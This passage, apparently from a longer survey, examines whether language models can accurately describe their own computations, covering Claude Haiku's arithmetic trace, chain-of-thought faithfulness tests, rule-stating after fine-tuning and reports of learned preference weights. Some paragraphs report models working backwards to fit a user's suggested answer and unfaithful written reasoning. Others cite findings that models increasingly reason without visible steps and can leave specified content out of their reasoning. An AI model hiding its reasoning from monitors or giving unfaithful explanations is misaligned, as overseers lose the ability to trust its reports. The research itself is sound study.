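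| Carry the 1 | None found |
| Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | None found; the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum |

The first step is therefore roughly right, but the trace does not support the other two. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku produced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum, so the conversation had not made Haiku switch to the schoolbook method. The procedure Haiku described gives the right answer, but it apparently isn't the one Haiku used.

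The model seems to have learned to add and to explain addition from different signals. Training on a text containing "36 + 59 = 95" adjusts the weights to make 95 more probable, whatever computation they use. Training on a teacher's explanation of addition adjusts them to predict the teacher's words, which describe carrying. Nothing in this process compares the explanation with the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, more cautiously describes the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation as something that "may reflect" this difference in training.

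The caution is appropriate because the graph shows how the model computed 95 but not how it produced its explanation. The explanation could have drawn on the earlier computation, since attention gives later tokens access to activations at earlier ones. Experimenters can test whether an explanation draws on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the explanation changes, as in the concept-injection experiments described in a later section.

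Work on other models offers indirect support for the proposed cause. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for the circuits that five open models use for various tasks. The models used similar circuits to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 whether it was written in digits or in words. They used different circuits to spell out the same expression in words without calculating it, and to do purely linguistic tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are". A model can therefore use different circuits for the same expression depending on the task. But none of the tasks involved explaining a calculation, so the results don't show that explaining and calculating use separate circuits.

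### What one exchange can support

Anthropic concluded that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies for mental arithmetic. That conclusion is open to doubt because "How did you get that?" is often a request for a way to check the answer. Someone who knows by heart that 12 times 12 is 144 might reply that ten twelves are 120 and two more are 24. If the question is understood that way, Haiku's answer was a good one, and it is not evidence about whether the model could have described its own computation. The wording counts somewhat against this defence, because "I added the ones" is a statement about what happened. But training on human explanations would produce that wording whichever way the model took the question.

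A more specific question would ask about the computation inside the network and describe both methods. Lindsey and colleagues quote only the open question, so their case is much stronger evidence that Haiku stated the wrong procedure than that it had no information about the right one.

The trace is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a toy network whose steps were known in advance. The transcoder reproduced the right outputs but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Training a transcoder to use few features can favour such shortcuts. A carry is an intermediate step, so it might disappear from a trace in this way.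 The interventions on the original model make it less likely that Haiku's answer depended on a carry, but they don't exclude it. As the previous section explained, small networks can pass this kind of test for more than one procedure.

Finally, the case concerns a single model that was two years old by late 2026. Later studies have traced arithmetic in other models, mostly open ones, but they cover how models add, not how models explain their addition. So we can't assume that a current model would give the same answer as Haiku, or that its answer would be wrong.

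### Heuristics, circles and carries

Researchers don't fully agree about how language models add. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues propose that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 90 and 100, a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, or two equal inputs. No single pattern determines the answer, but each makes some answers more probable, and the correct one gets the most support overall. Ameisen and colleagues consider their own findings broadly consistent with this account.

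On the other account, models place numbers on circles and add by rotating, much like the small networks that do clock arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes the addition circuit in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, mentioned in the previous section, as a set of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9, and adding them leads to position 5. On the circle with period 100, adding them leads to position 95. The larger circle is not enough by itself because neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse, compared with 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10.

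So large circles would supply the sum's approximate size and small ones its last digit, which resembles the two paths in Haiku. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 counts as a heuristic in the first account, and in the second it could be responding to a position on a circle. The accounts would differ more clearly in how a model fails. If the heuristics are separate, damaging one should affect only the sums it helps with, while damaging a circle should affect all sums in a regular pattern.

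Two studies from 2026 provide more evidence about which parts of a model do arithmetic than about the method those parts use. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and computer code. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The neurons also fell into the same families of heuristics across formats, but the researchers sorted them with Nikankin's categories, so this result doesn't show whether the models use heuristics or circles.

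de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found less overlap when they wrote the numbers out as words. Their 13 models had a median accuracy of 87.4% on sums in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The more a model's circuit for English sums overlapped with its circuit for digits, the better it did in English. The contrast with the Llama result is less sharp than it looks, because Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons using only problems that the models got right, whereas de Varda and colleagues included many that they got wrong. The second team also states plainly that it can measure whether two formats use the same units but can't infer what those units compute.

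Other models may internally do something like carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a value off a network's activations, on a model adding three-digit numbers. By layer 19, the probes detected carries with nearly 100% accuracy. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats many wrong digits as carrying errors, taking a digit that is one too low to mean that the model lost a carry. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The inputs determine whether a sum involves a carry, so a probe may detect the carry in a network that represents the inputs and the total well, even if the network never uses one.

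*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a more informative test, close to the one suggested above for Haiku. In the sum 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activations of the last-digit circuit with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If that circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. If it supplied only the last digit, the answer should become 572. They concluded that the circuits for different digits work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. A model like this may do something that could fairly be called carrying, although not in the order taught in school.

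For Haiku and this sum, we can be fairly confident that one path estimates the size of the answer while another finds its last digit. If the model had given that explanation, an experimenter could have marked it correct. The trace doesn't support the explanation "I carried the 1," but because the method has gaps, we can't call it disproved. If the model had said that it rotated numbers around circles, nobody could yet mark that explanation right or wrong.

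### When written steps are part of the procedure

Haiku gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Steps that a model writes before answering, called a chain of thought, can help because each new token becomes part of the input. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, like a person working on paper. The steps are part of the procedure if the answer depends on what they contain. Otherwise, they only describe a way to get the answer.

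Lindsey and colleagues found examples of both in Haiku. Asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed features for that intermediate step. In another problem, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, and multiply the result by 5. The user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

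A common way to test whether a model depends on a written step is to alter the step and see whether the next one changes. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, the model might write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a digit in one of these numbers, for instance turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the next result became 641. Averaged over the steps, the next result changed to match only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time. Otherwise it gave the original answer, which it must have got from something other than the altered number.

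The researchers also let the model continue freely after an alteration and classified 60 of the continuations by hand:

- In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
- In 13.3%, it carried on with the wrong number but still gave the right sum at the end.
- In 10%, it added a step that made the wrong number fit, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325.
- In 3.3%, it followed the error through to a wrong answer.

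The second and third groups look like justifications of an answer the model already had. The first is harder to interpret, because a model could detect the error either by checking the calculation or by comparing its result with an answer the model had already computed.

The steps may still play a part in the other 60.7% of ordinary cases, because Kang and colleagues found signs that altering the text itself changes how the model works. When they altered the model's activations in its middle layers instead, the next result followed the change more often, perhaps because the early layers had no chance to detect a problem. The edited numbers also had more influence when the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered calculations. So the model may normally rely on a written step but stop once the step looks wrong, which means that a test that alters the text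 can underestimate how much the text matters.

Three-digit addition is also easy enough that a model may not need the written steps. When a model can't solve a problem without writing, its answer must depend partly on the text, though not necessarily in the way a reader would suppose. It therefore matters how hard a problem the model can solve without writing anything down.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how difficult a mathematics problem AI models can solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the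 problems' difficulty and don't measure how often models solve hard problems this way in ordinary use.

The range of problems that models can solve without written steps will probably keep growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. More of what models write before answering could then be optional, as it may already be for three-digit sums.

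AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. A step missing from the text may therefore still have taken place inside the network. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models leave steps out without being told to.

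## Experiments on stating a rule learned from examples

To judge Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59, researchers first had to find out how the model adds, and their trace of its computation had gaps. Other experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the rule themselves, so they already know the correct answer. They fine-tune a model on examples of the rule without stating it, then ask the model what the rule is. The model can't recite the answer, as it could recite the schoolbook method for addition, because the training examples don't state it.

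Experimenters still have to check that the model learned the intended rule and not a similar one, usually by testing the model on new cases. They also need a baseline, because a model that has learned nothing may guess a common rule correctly.

### Functions with meaningless names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions of whole numbers, including x + 14, 3x + 2 and the remainder after dividing x by 3. Each function had a random six-letter name, such as "gtipfi". A typical training example was short Python code that applied gtipfi to a number between −99 and 98, followed by the output. For eight functions, including 3x + 2, the researchers added examples that combined the function with a number or another function. They repeated the training ten times with new names, using 96,000 examples each time.

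They then asked questions such as "What function does gtipfi compute?" and requested a definition in Python. A program ran each definition on a range of inputs and marked it correct if it implemented the right function. For the baseline, the researchers asked about the other names and counted how often the model gave the same definition. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

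The fine-tuned models could define most of the simple functions but did poorly on those that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. Results also differed between functions that look equally easy. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. They had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but couldn't give the correct one. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why results differ between such similar functions, and warn that results for single functions are noisy. In a separate run, models could define even x + 883, so a function doesn't need to be common in ordinary text for models to define it.

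The models could also invert functions. When told that a function had returned −76, they could name an input that would produce it, although the input had always come first in training. Combining two functions was harder. The models had seen the functions only in single input-output pairs, and they beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function after another and by 20% when adding or subtracting two.

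The names may have helped by giving the models something to associate with what they had learned. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on a mixture of two of five possible functions, without naming either. The models then had to pick the right pair from a list. They did poorly, though better than the baseline.

### Sorting strings of words

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) found a much wider gap between using a rule and stating it. The models had to label five-word strings as "True" or "False" according to rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit".

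In one experiment, the prompt contained 64 labelled strings and the models received no further training. For each model, the researchers took the three rules it applied most accurately and asked it to state them. Curie, a small model in the GPT-3 family, applied its three rules correctly 94% of the time but stated them correctly only 1%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 99% and 7%, and GPT-4 scored 100% and 72%. When the researchers offered two candidate rules, GPT-4 always chose the right one, while the other models did no better than chance.

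In another experiment, they fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model to classify strings, then selected ten rules it had learned perfectly. They trained it further on strings altered to distinguish a rule from similar ones, for instance by misspelling a word. The model then classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly, but it failed to state any of the ten rules in 200 attempts. After training on correct explanations of other rules, it scored above zero on only three of the ten.

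This failure is striking because each prompt still contained 32 labelled strings from which the model could have worked out the rule. It may be partly because OpenAI had trained GPT-4, but not this version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. But if GPT-3 had only misunderstood what kind of answer the researchers wanted, practice with correct explanations should have helped more.

The model may also have followed rules slightly different from the intended ones. When Sherburn and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of the training, accuracy on strings altered in that way exceeded 90% for only three of the ten rules. They allowed for this possibility by accepting any statement that matched the model's behaviour on a wide range of strings, even if it wasn't the intended rule. They finished most of this work by June 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

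### Risky choices, insecure code and a secret word

Jan Betley and colleagues applied the same design to dispositions in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options, without labelling either option as risky. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one of these models described its predisposition towards lotteries as "Risk-seeking". Another of their models learned to write code with security flaws, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes its self-description, "The code I write is insecure".

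In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. In the third, the model plays a game in which it tries to get the user to say a secret word without saying it first itself.

| What the model learned | Model | Example of a question | Answers that described the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
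| To take risks | Gemma-2-9B | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| To write insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% |
| To make the user say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| To make the user say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | The same, with other words | 68% |

These rates are high, but a correct answer may not be a report about the model itself. If training made words related to risk more likely in every context, that alone would make the model answer "risk" to the first question. Several descriptions could also fit the same choices. A model that always takes a 50% chance of a large prize over a small guaranteed one might be seeking risk or choosing the larger number. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the guaranteed prize the larger one.

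Models that learn to give wrong answers to trivia questions can become harmful in other ways too. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models into this state and then out of it. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful during this state than before or after it. These ratings followed the models' general behaviour, which the trivia answers don't describe. However, a model that has started to write like a villain might call itself harmful because villains in stories do.

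Models report a learned rule less reliably when the rule has a condition. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The trained model made the right choice on nearly all new examples, yet it was worse than the untrained model at reporting that a trigger existed. Betley's models had done better at this. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method of training models to report what they have learned, and says that models without such training do this unreliably.

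### Banned ingredients

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, taught Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar without mentioning a ban in any training prompt. One version learned by imitating its own recipes, in which a program had replaced the five ingredients with substitutes such as olive oil for butter. A second version wrote eight recipes for each dish, and the training made those with fewer banned ingredients more likely. A third was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out when writing about its own cooking and for including them when writing about a chef's.

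Agarwal then asked each version about 100 new dishes:

| | Untrained | Imitation | Reward for avoiding | Reward for telling self from chef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which it would use none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Dishes for which it says a chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Ingredients it names as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Answers naming at least one when told that it has been trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

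The first two training methods made the model comply but lowered its reporting score below the untrained model's. Agarwal concludes that the training eroded an ability to report constraints. The untrained model, however, had no ban to report. It uses at least one of the five ingredients in 96% of dishes, so when it says it avoids garlic, it is probably wrong about itself but still gains a point. The version with the highest score, 0.76, complied in only 3% of dishes. The score therefore partly measures how readily a model mentions the five ingredients. A score of five is also unrealistic, because the question asks which ingredients a traditional chef would use but the model would not, and few traditional dishes contain all five.

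The low scores of the two compliant versions are still informative, because these versions followed a ban but rarely reported it. Agarwal attributes this to their having learned to suppress certain words instead of a rule about their own cooking. They also left the ingredients out when describing what a chef would use, and a model that no longer writes "garlic" can't list garlic as something it avoids. A yes-or-no question such as "Do you avoid garlic?" would be a fairer test, since the model could answer it without writing the word.

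Agarwal supplemented the 900 recipes used for imitation with 20 questions and answers that named all five ingredients. The reporting score stayed at 0.16. When the question mentioned the training, the share of answers that named at least one ingredient rose from 19% to 43%. Compliance fell from 90% to 78%.

To test whether the activations contained information about the ban, Agarwal trained probes on them to predict, from the prompt alone, which of the five ingredients the recipe would omit. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, 6.4 points better than always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient (77.4%). Nearly all of the gain came from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal notes that the probe may have detected the cuisine rather than the ban, since a Scandinavian salmon dish would have no soy sauce even without a ban.

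The model's own list of the ingredients it would use predicted its recipes better than the probe, at 87.8%. Agarwal infers that the model could use information about the ban and failed only when it had to list what it avoids. However, listing the ingredients is already most of writing a recipe, so this agreement is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The figures also conflict. Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in this test, whereas the two compliant versions left all five ingredients out of more than 90% of their recipes. The same model can't have produced both results, so it is unclear whether the probed model had learned the ban at all.

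The experiment used a single model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and larger models seem to do better. In the four tasks for which Treutlein and colleagues trained both models, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at using and stating what it had learned. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the grammatical knowledge implicit in the probabilities models assign to sentences with their answers to questions about grammar. In the languages with the most resources, the gap in accuracy between the two was 0.473 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and 0.070 for the one with 27 billion. This suggests that a larger model might have done better on Agarwal's questions, although judging a sentence is easier than stating the rule behind the judgment, as Quine's native speakers show.

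### Rules picked up within a prompt

A model can also learn a rule from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed models five examples of a rule for transforming lists of numbers. One such rule replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the last two, so [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7]. With lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 stated the rule correctly in 44% of cases but transformed a new list correctly in 79%.

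The researchers suggest that models often rely on similar examples instead of a general rule. For example, a model that has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] can adjust that answer slightly to guess that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. If so, a model that can't state the general rule may never have used one. But part of the gap between applying rules and stating them came from how the researchers asked. In one comparison, giving a model five solved problems of the same type raised its accuracy in stating rules from 46% to 63%, while its accuracy on new lists stayed at 76%.

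*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a text-based adventure game. To defeat a guardian, the player needs the right weapon, which is determined by a hidden rule. For example, the guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and the guardian's role might determine its colour. The prompt describes earlier adventures that together provide enough information to work out the rule. The researchers scored how efficiently a player succeeded, giving full marks for success at the first attempt and none for trying every possibility. Separately, they asked the player to describe the rule.

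Humans beat the best model by 13% on efficient success and by 30% on describing the rule. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 in humans and 0.54 in models. People who missed the rule generally couldn't play efficiently, but some models, especially Gemini 3.1 Flash, had some success even though their descriptions were almost always wrong. Only seven people took part, so the human figures are rough.

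Copying explains some of the models' success. In one task, the models did better with an incomplete set of accounts than with a complete one, although only the complete set was enough to identify the rule. Their success rate followed the odds of picking the right weapon at random from those mentioned in the accounts. A correct choice in this task is therefore poor evidence that a model had found the rule, whether or not it could describe one.

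### What fine-tuning changes

Models can sometimes state a rule they learned in training. To investigate where these statements come from, Wang and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, and examined what they added to the model's activations. For each task, the adapter added nearly the same pattern whatever the text, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training had in effect produced a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

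The researchers also trained such a vector directly, without an adapter. When the task was to learn a function, they added the vector only where the function's name appeared. With this vector alone, the model could describe a function such as 3x + 2, or identify itself as risky. In a model trained to be cautious, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", as well as "clarinet".

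They propose that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that many of its circuits use these representations. Training finds a vector that activates the right concept, which changes both the model's choices and its description of them. If so, the model can describe its choices without observing them, because the choices and the description have a common cause. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* presents this as evidence that the self-description is partly introspective. But the vector might also just make the model talk like a risk-taker. To distinguish these interpretations, researchers would need to test whether the model knows more about itself than an outside observer could.

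Bozoukov and colleagues found similar vectors for insecure code and for the secret words. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. When the researchers used one in place of the other, only 10% to 22% of answers described the behaviour in question. So the models seem to have learned a separate piece of knowledge in each case rather than a general ability to describe themselves.

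Whether a model can state a rule it has learned can also depend on which layers the training changes. Wang and colleagues found that a model could state the rule 3x + 2 when they put an adapter in a single early layer, but hardly ever when they put adapters in every layer. They suspect that the adapters in every layer fitted the training examples too closely, which would mean that they produced the right outputs without activating a concept the model could describe.

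### Could the model be testing itself?

A model that can compute gtipfi could identify the function by trying a few inputs. If it gets 2 for 0, 5 for 1 and 8 for 2, it can infer that the function is 3x + 2. A model that writes out its reasoning could do this in text, but Treutlein's models had to answer immediately, so they would have had to do it within the network.

Treutlein and colleagues think this is unlikely. They gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, and it did worse on the same questions. If it had trouble finding the function from real examples, it would probably have more trouble with examples it first had to recall or imagine. The argument is reasonable for GPT-3.5 but not conclusive, because the model still beat the baseline on the functions task with examples in the prompt. It is weaker for recent models, which can solve much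 harder problems without writing out steps.

Their experiment with biased coins suggests a more direct test. They trained models to predict the flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and all the models learned to give heads a probability above 90%. A model that used its own predictions to state the probability should report more than 90%, while one that summarized the training examples should report 80%. When the researchers scored the stated probabilities against the learned values instead of the true ones, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so the results don't settle which method the models use.

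The coin experiments also show that the rule experimenters install may differ from the one a model learns. Training a model to describe itself can widen this difference. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so experimenters have to measure the behaviour again before scoring the predictions.

Even if a model tests itself, it learns only what an observer with the same inputs and outputs could learn. It would be like the agent that runs itself on the input 3 to find out whether it adds 2 or doubles.

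### What "3x + 2" leaves open

A correct definition of gtipfi is better evidence of self-knowledge than Haiku's explanation of how it adds. When the name stands for a different function, the model tends to give a different definition, whereas nobody has shown that Haiku would have explained itself differently if it had added in another way. The model has also got from a set of points to a formula, which Hintikka's experimenter with the complete curve could not do.

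But the formula only identifies a function. The program that marked the answers accepted any definition with the right outputs, so x + x + x + 2 and 3(x + 1) − 1 would also have counted as correct. These are different procedures, and the model might use none of them. It saw each of the 198 possible inputs about 13 times in training, so it could have memorized the outputs. Testing it on inputs outside that range can reveal memorization, but can't show whether the model triples the number before it adds 2.

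The same is true of a simpler function such as x + 59. For a model that adds as Haiku does, "It adds 59" would be a correct definition but would leave out both of the paths that produce the answer. If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning may only link a new name to a concept the model already has, while existing circuits do the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues also found that repeating the training with a different random start produced quite different vectors for the same function. Different vectors may have the same effect on later layers, so this doesn't prove that the procedures differ, but the definition doesn't show which vector the model has.

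Rules for sorting objects raise the same problem. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, had language models learn made-up words with meanings such as "blue or small, but not both". The models' answers resembled those of human participants at least as closely as the predictions of programs that build rules from "and", "or" and "not" did. But the models' answers also differed from those predictions in ways that make it unlikely that the models work like the programs internally. So "blue or small, but not both" could correctly describe which objects a model accepts, even if the model never combines the two conditions in that way.

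Sherburn and colleagues therefore treat a correct statement as necessary but not sufficient for a model to have explained its own process, since the statement might only be the most likely continuation of the text. An experimenter would still need a replacement test to find out whether a model computes 3x + 2 by tripling first. For example, the experimenter could give the model the input 7, change 21 to 24 in its activations, and check whether the answer changes from 23 to 26.

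## Experiments on reporting the weights behind a decision

A correct definition of 3x + 2 contains only two numbers, and the formula may have appeared many times in the ordinary text a model was trained on. Many decisions depend on more numbers because they involve weighing several considerations against each other. Someone choosing a flat may care a lot about high ceilings, less about size and hardly at all about the walk to the shops. If experimenters pick the strength of each preference at random and install it by fine-tuning, a model that reports all the strengths correctly is unlikely to be guessing.

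### Macbeth buys a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 agents and gave each one its own type of decision. An agent named Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and one named Thor between refrigerators. Each agent's two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A positive weight means the agent wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means it wants less.

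The agent chooses whichever option o has the higher score:

w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here w₁ is the weight of the first attribute, and o₁ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1.

A made-up case with three attributes shows how the rule works. Floor area runs from 50 to 150 square metres, ceiling height from 2 to 4 metres, and the walk to the shops from 0 to 20 minutes.

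| | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 120 m² (0.7) | 70 m² (0.2) | −42 | −12 |
| Ceiling height | 100 | 3.0 m (0.5) | 2.6 m (0.3) | 50 | 30 |
| Walk to the shops | 20 | 4 min (0.2) | 14 min (0.7) | 4 | 14 |
| Total | | | | 12 | 32 |

Macbeth chooses flat B, although it is smaller, has lower ceilings and is further from the shops. Common sense would have predicted flat A.

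The models trained on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in all. The examples gave the options and the choice but never the weights. Since fine-tuning may install slightly different weights from the intended ones, the researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per agent and inferred the weights it had actually learned. They used logistic regression, which assumes that

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅)),

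where d₁ is A's rescaled value on the first attribute minus B's. The method looks for the weights b that best explain all the choices together. A single choice reveals little. In the example the differences are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5, so choosing B suggests only that 0.5b₁ + 0.2b₂ − 0.5b₃ is negative, which is true of countless sets of weights. Fifty choices narrow them down a good deal.

Finally, the researchers showed each model ten more pairs of options per agent and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model had to give the weights without stating a decision. Every question came in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its own choices. The researchers averaged the ten answers and calculated how well the reported weights correlated with the inferred ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly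 in step, 0 means they show no such pattern, and −1 means one set rises exactly as the other falls.

Three possible reports about Macbeth would score as follows:

| Report | Floor area | Ceiling height | Walk to the shops | Choice it implies | Correlation with the actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly right | −40 | 90 | 40 | B | 0.99 |
| Ordinary tastes | 80 | 50 | −70 | A | −0.19 |
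| Only the walk matters | 0 | 0 | 100 | B | 0 |

The third report predicts this choice correctly but is useless as an account of the weights. A report that halved all three weights would get a perfect score of 1, which is reasonable because it implies the same choices as the actual weights.

### How accurate the reports were

Both models learned to choose as intended. The inferred weights correlated with the installed ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' reports were less accurate, correlating with the inferred weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Squaring the correlation shows that GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its inferred weights, so many individual reports must have been quite inaccurate.

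The random weights guard against guesses based on typical human preferences, because Macbeth, for example, is as likely to want a small flat as a large one. But fine-tuning might have left some of a model's old preferences in place, and then a conventional answer would have been partly right. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put the same questions to the original models. The original models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights. So the fine-tuned models had acquired information about their new weights and could report it in numbers, although they had not been trained to report the weights.

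In a second stage, the researchers trained the models to report their weights by fine-tuning them again on correct answers for 50 of the agents. They tested the models on the other 50, then repeated this with the two halves swapped. They also trained the models on answers for all 100 agents and tested them on 100 new agents with new types of decision, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers had installed no weights for these decisions, so they inferred the models' existing preferences from 100 choices per agent.

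| Correlation of reported with inferred weights | GPT-4o, before training on reports | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed weights | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The models can't have memorized the answers in the first row, because they had seen those agents' choices but never their weights. Some of the improvement might come from learning how to use the scale. A model can learn from fifty correct answers that weights are often large and often negative, and this could improve its reports without giving it better access to the weights behind its decisions.

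The second row is harder to interpret. A model's existing preferences about cereal probably resemble most people's, so it could describe its own choices fairly well just by describing ordinary tastes. The training may have made the models better at expressing such tastes as numbers. The researchers compared each model with itself before and after training, which doesn't show how well an outsider would have guessed. They also tested only decisions that involve weighing several attributes, so we don't know whether the training would help a model report anything else, such as how it adds.

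### Two effects of the same training

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning might have taught a model to choose by certain weights and, as a side effect, to state them, without the statement depending on whatever drives the choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing. Both worked on the original experiment, and they say it doesn't rule this out. Similarly, a person may correctly say that they judged a risk by how easily examples came to mind, but say so only because they have read that people tend to do this.

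Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result on self-report, but they agree that the models may be retrieving a stored fact about their preferences instead of monitoring a decision. They also point out that anyone who can sample enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the researchers did. The model therefore has an advantage over an observer who sees a single conversation, but loses it if the observer can keep asking it to choose.

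These objections concern only the source of the reports, not their accuracy. As long as the weights stay the same, a stored description of them would be as accurate as one produced by monitoring them. If the weights changed, a report that depended on them would change too, while a separately stored description would become wrong.

### Choosing first, reporting later

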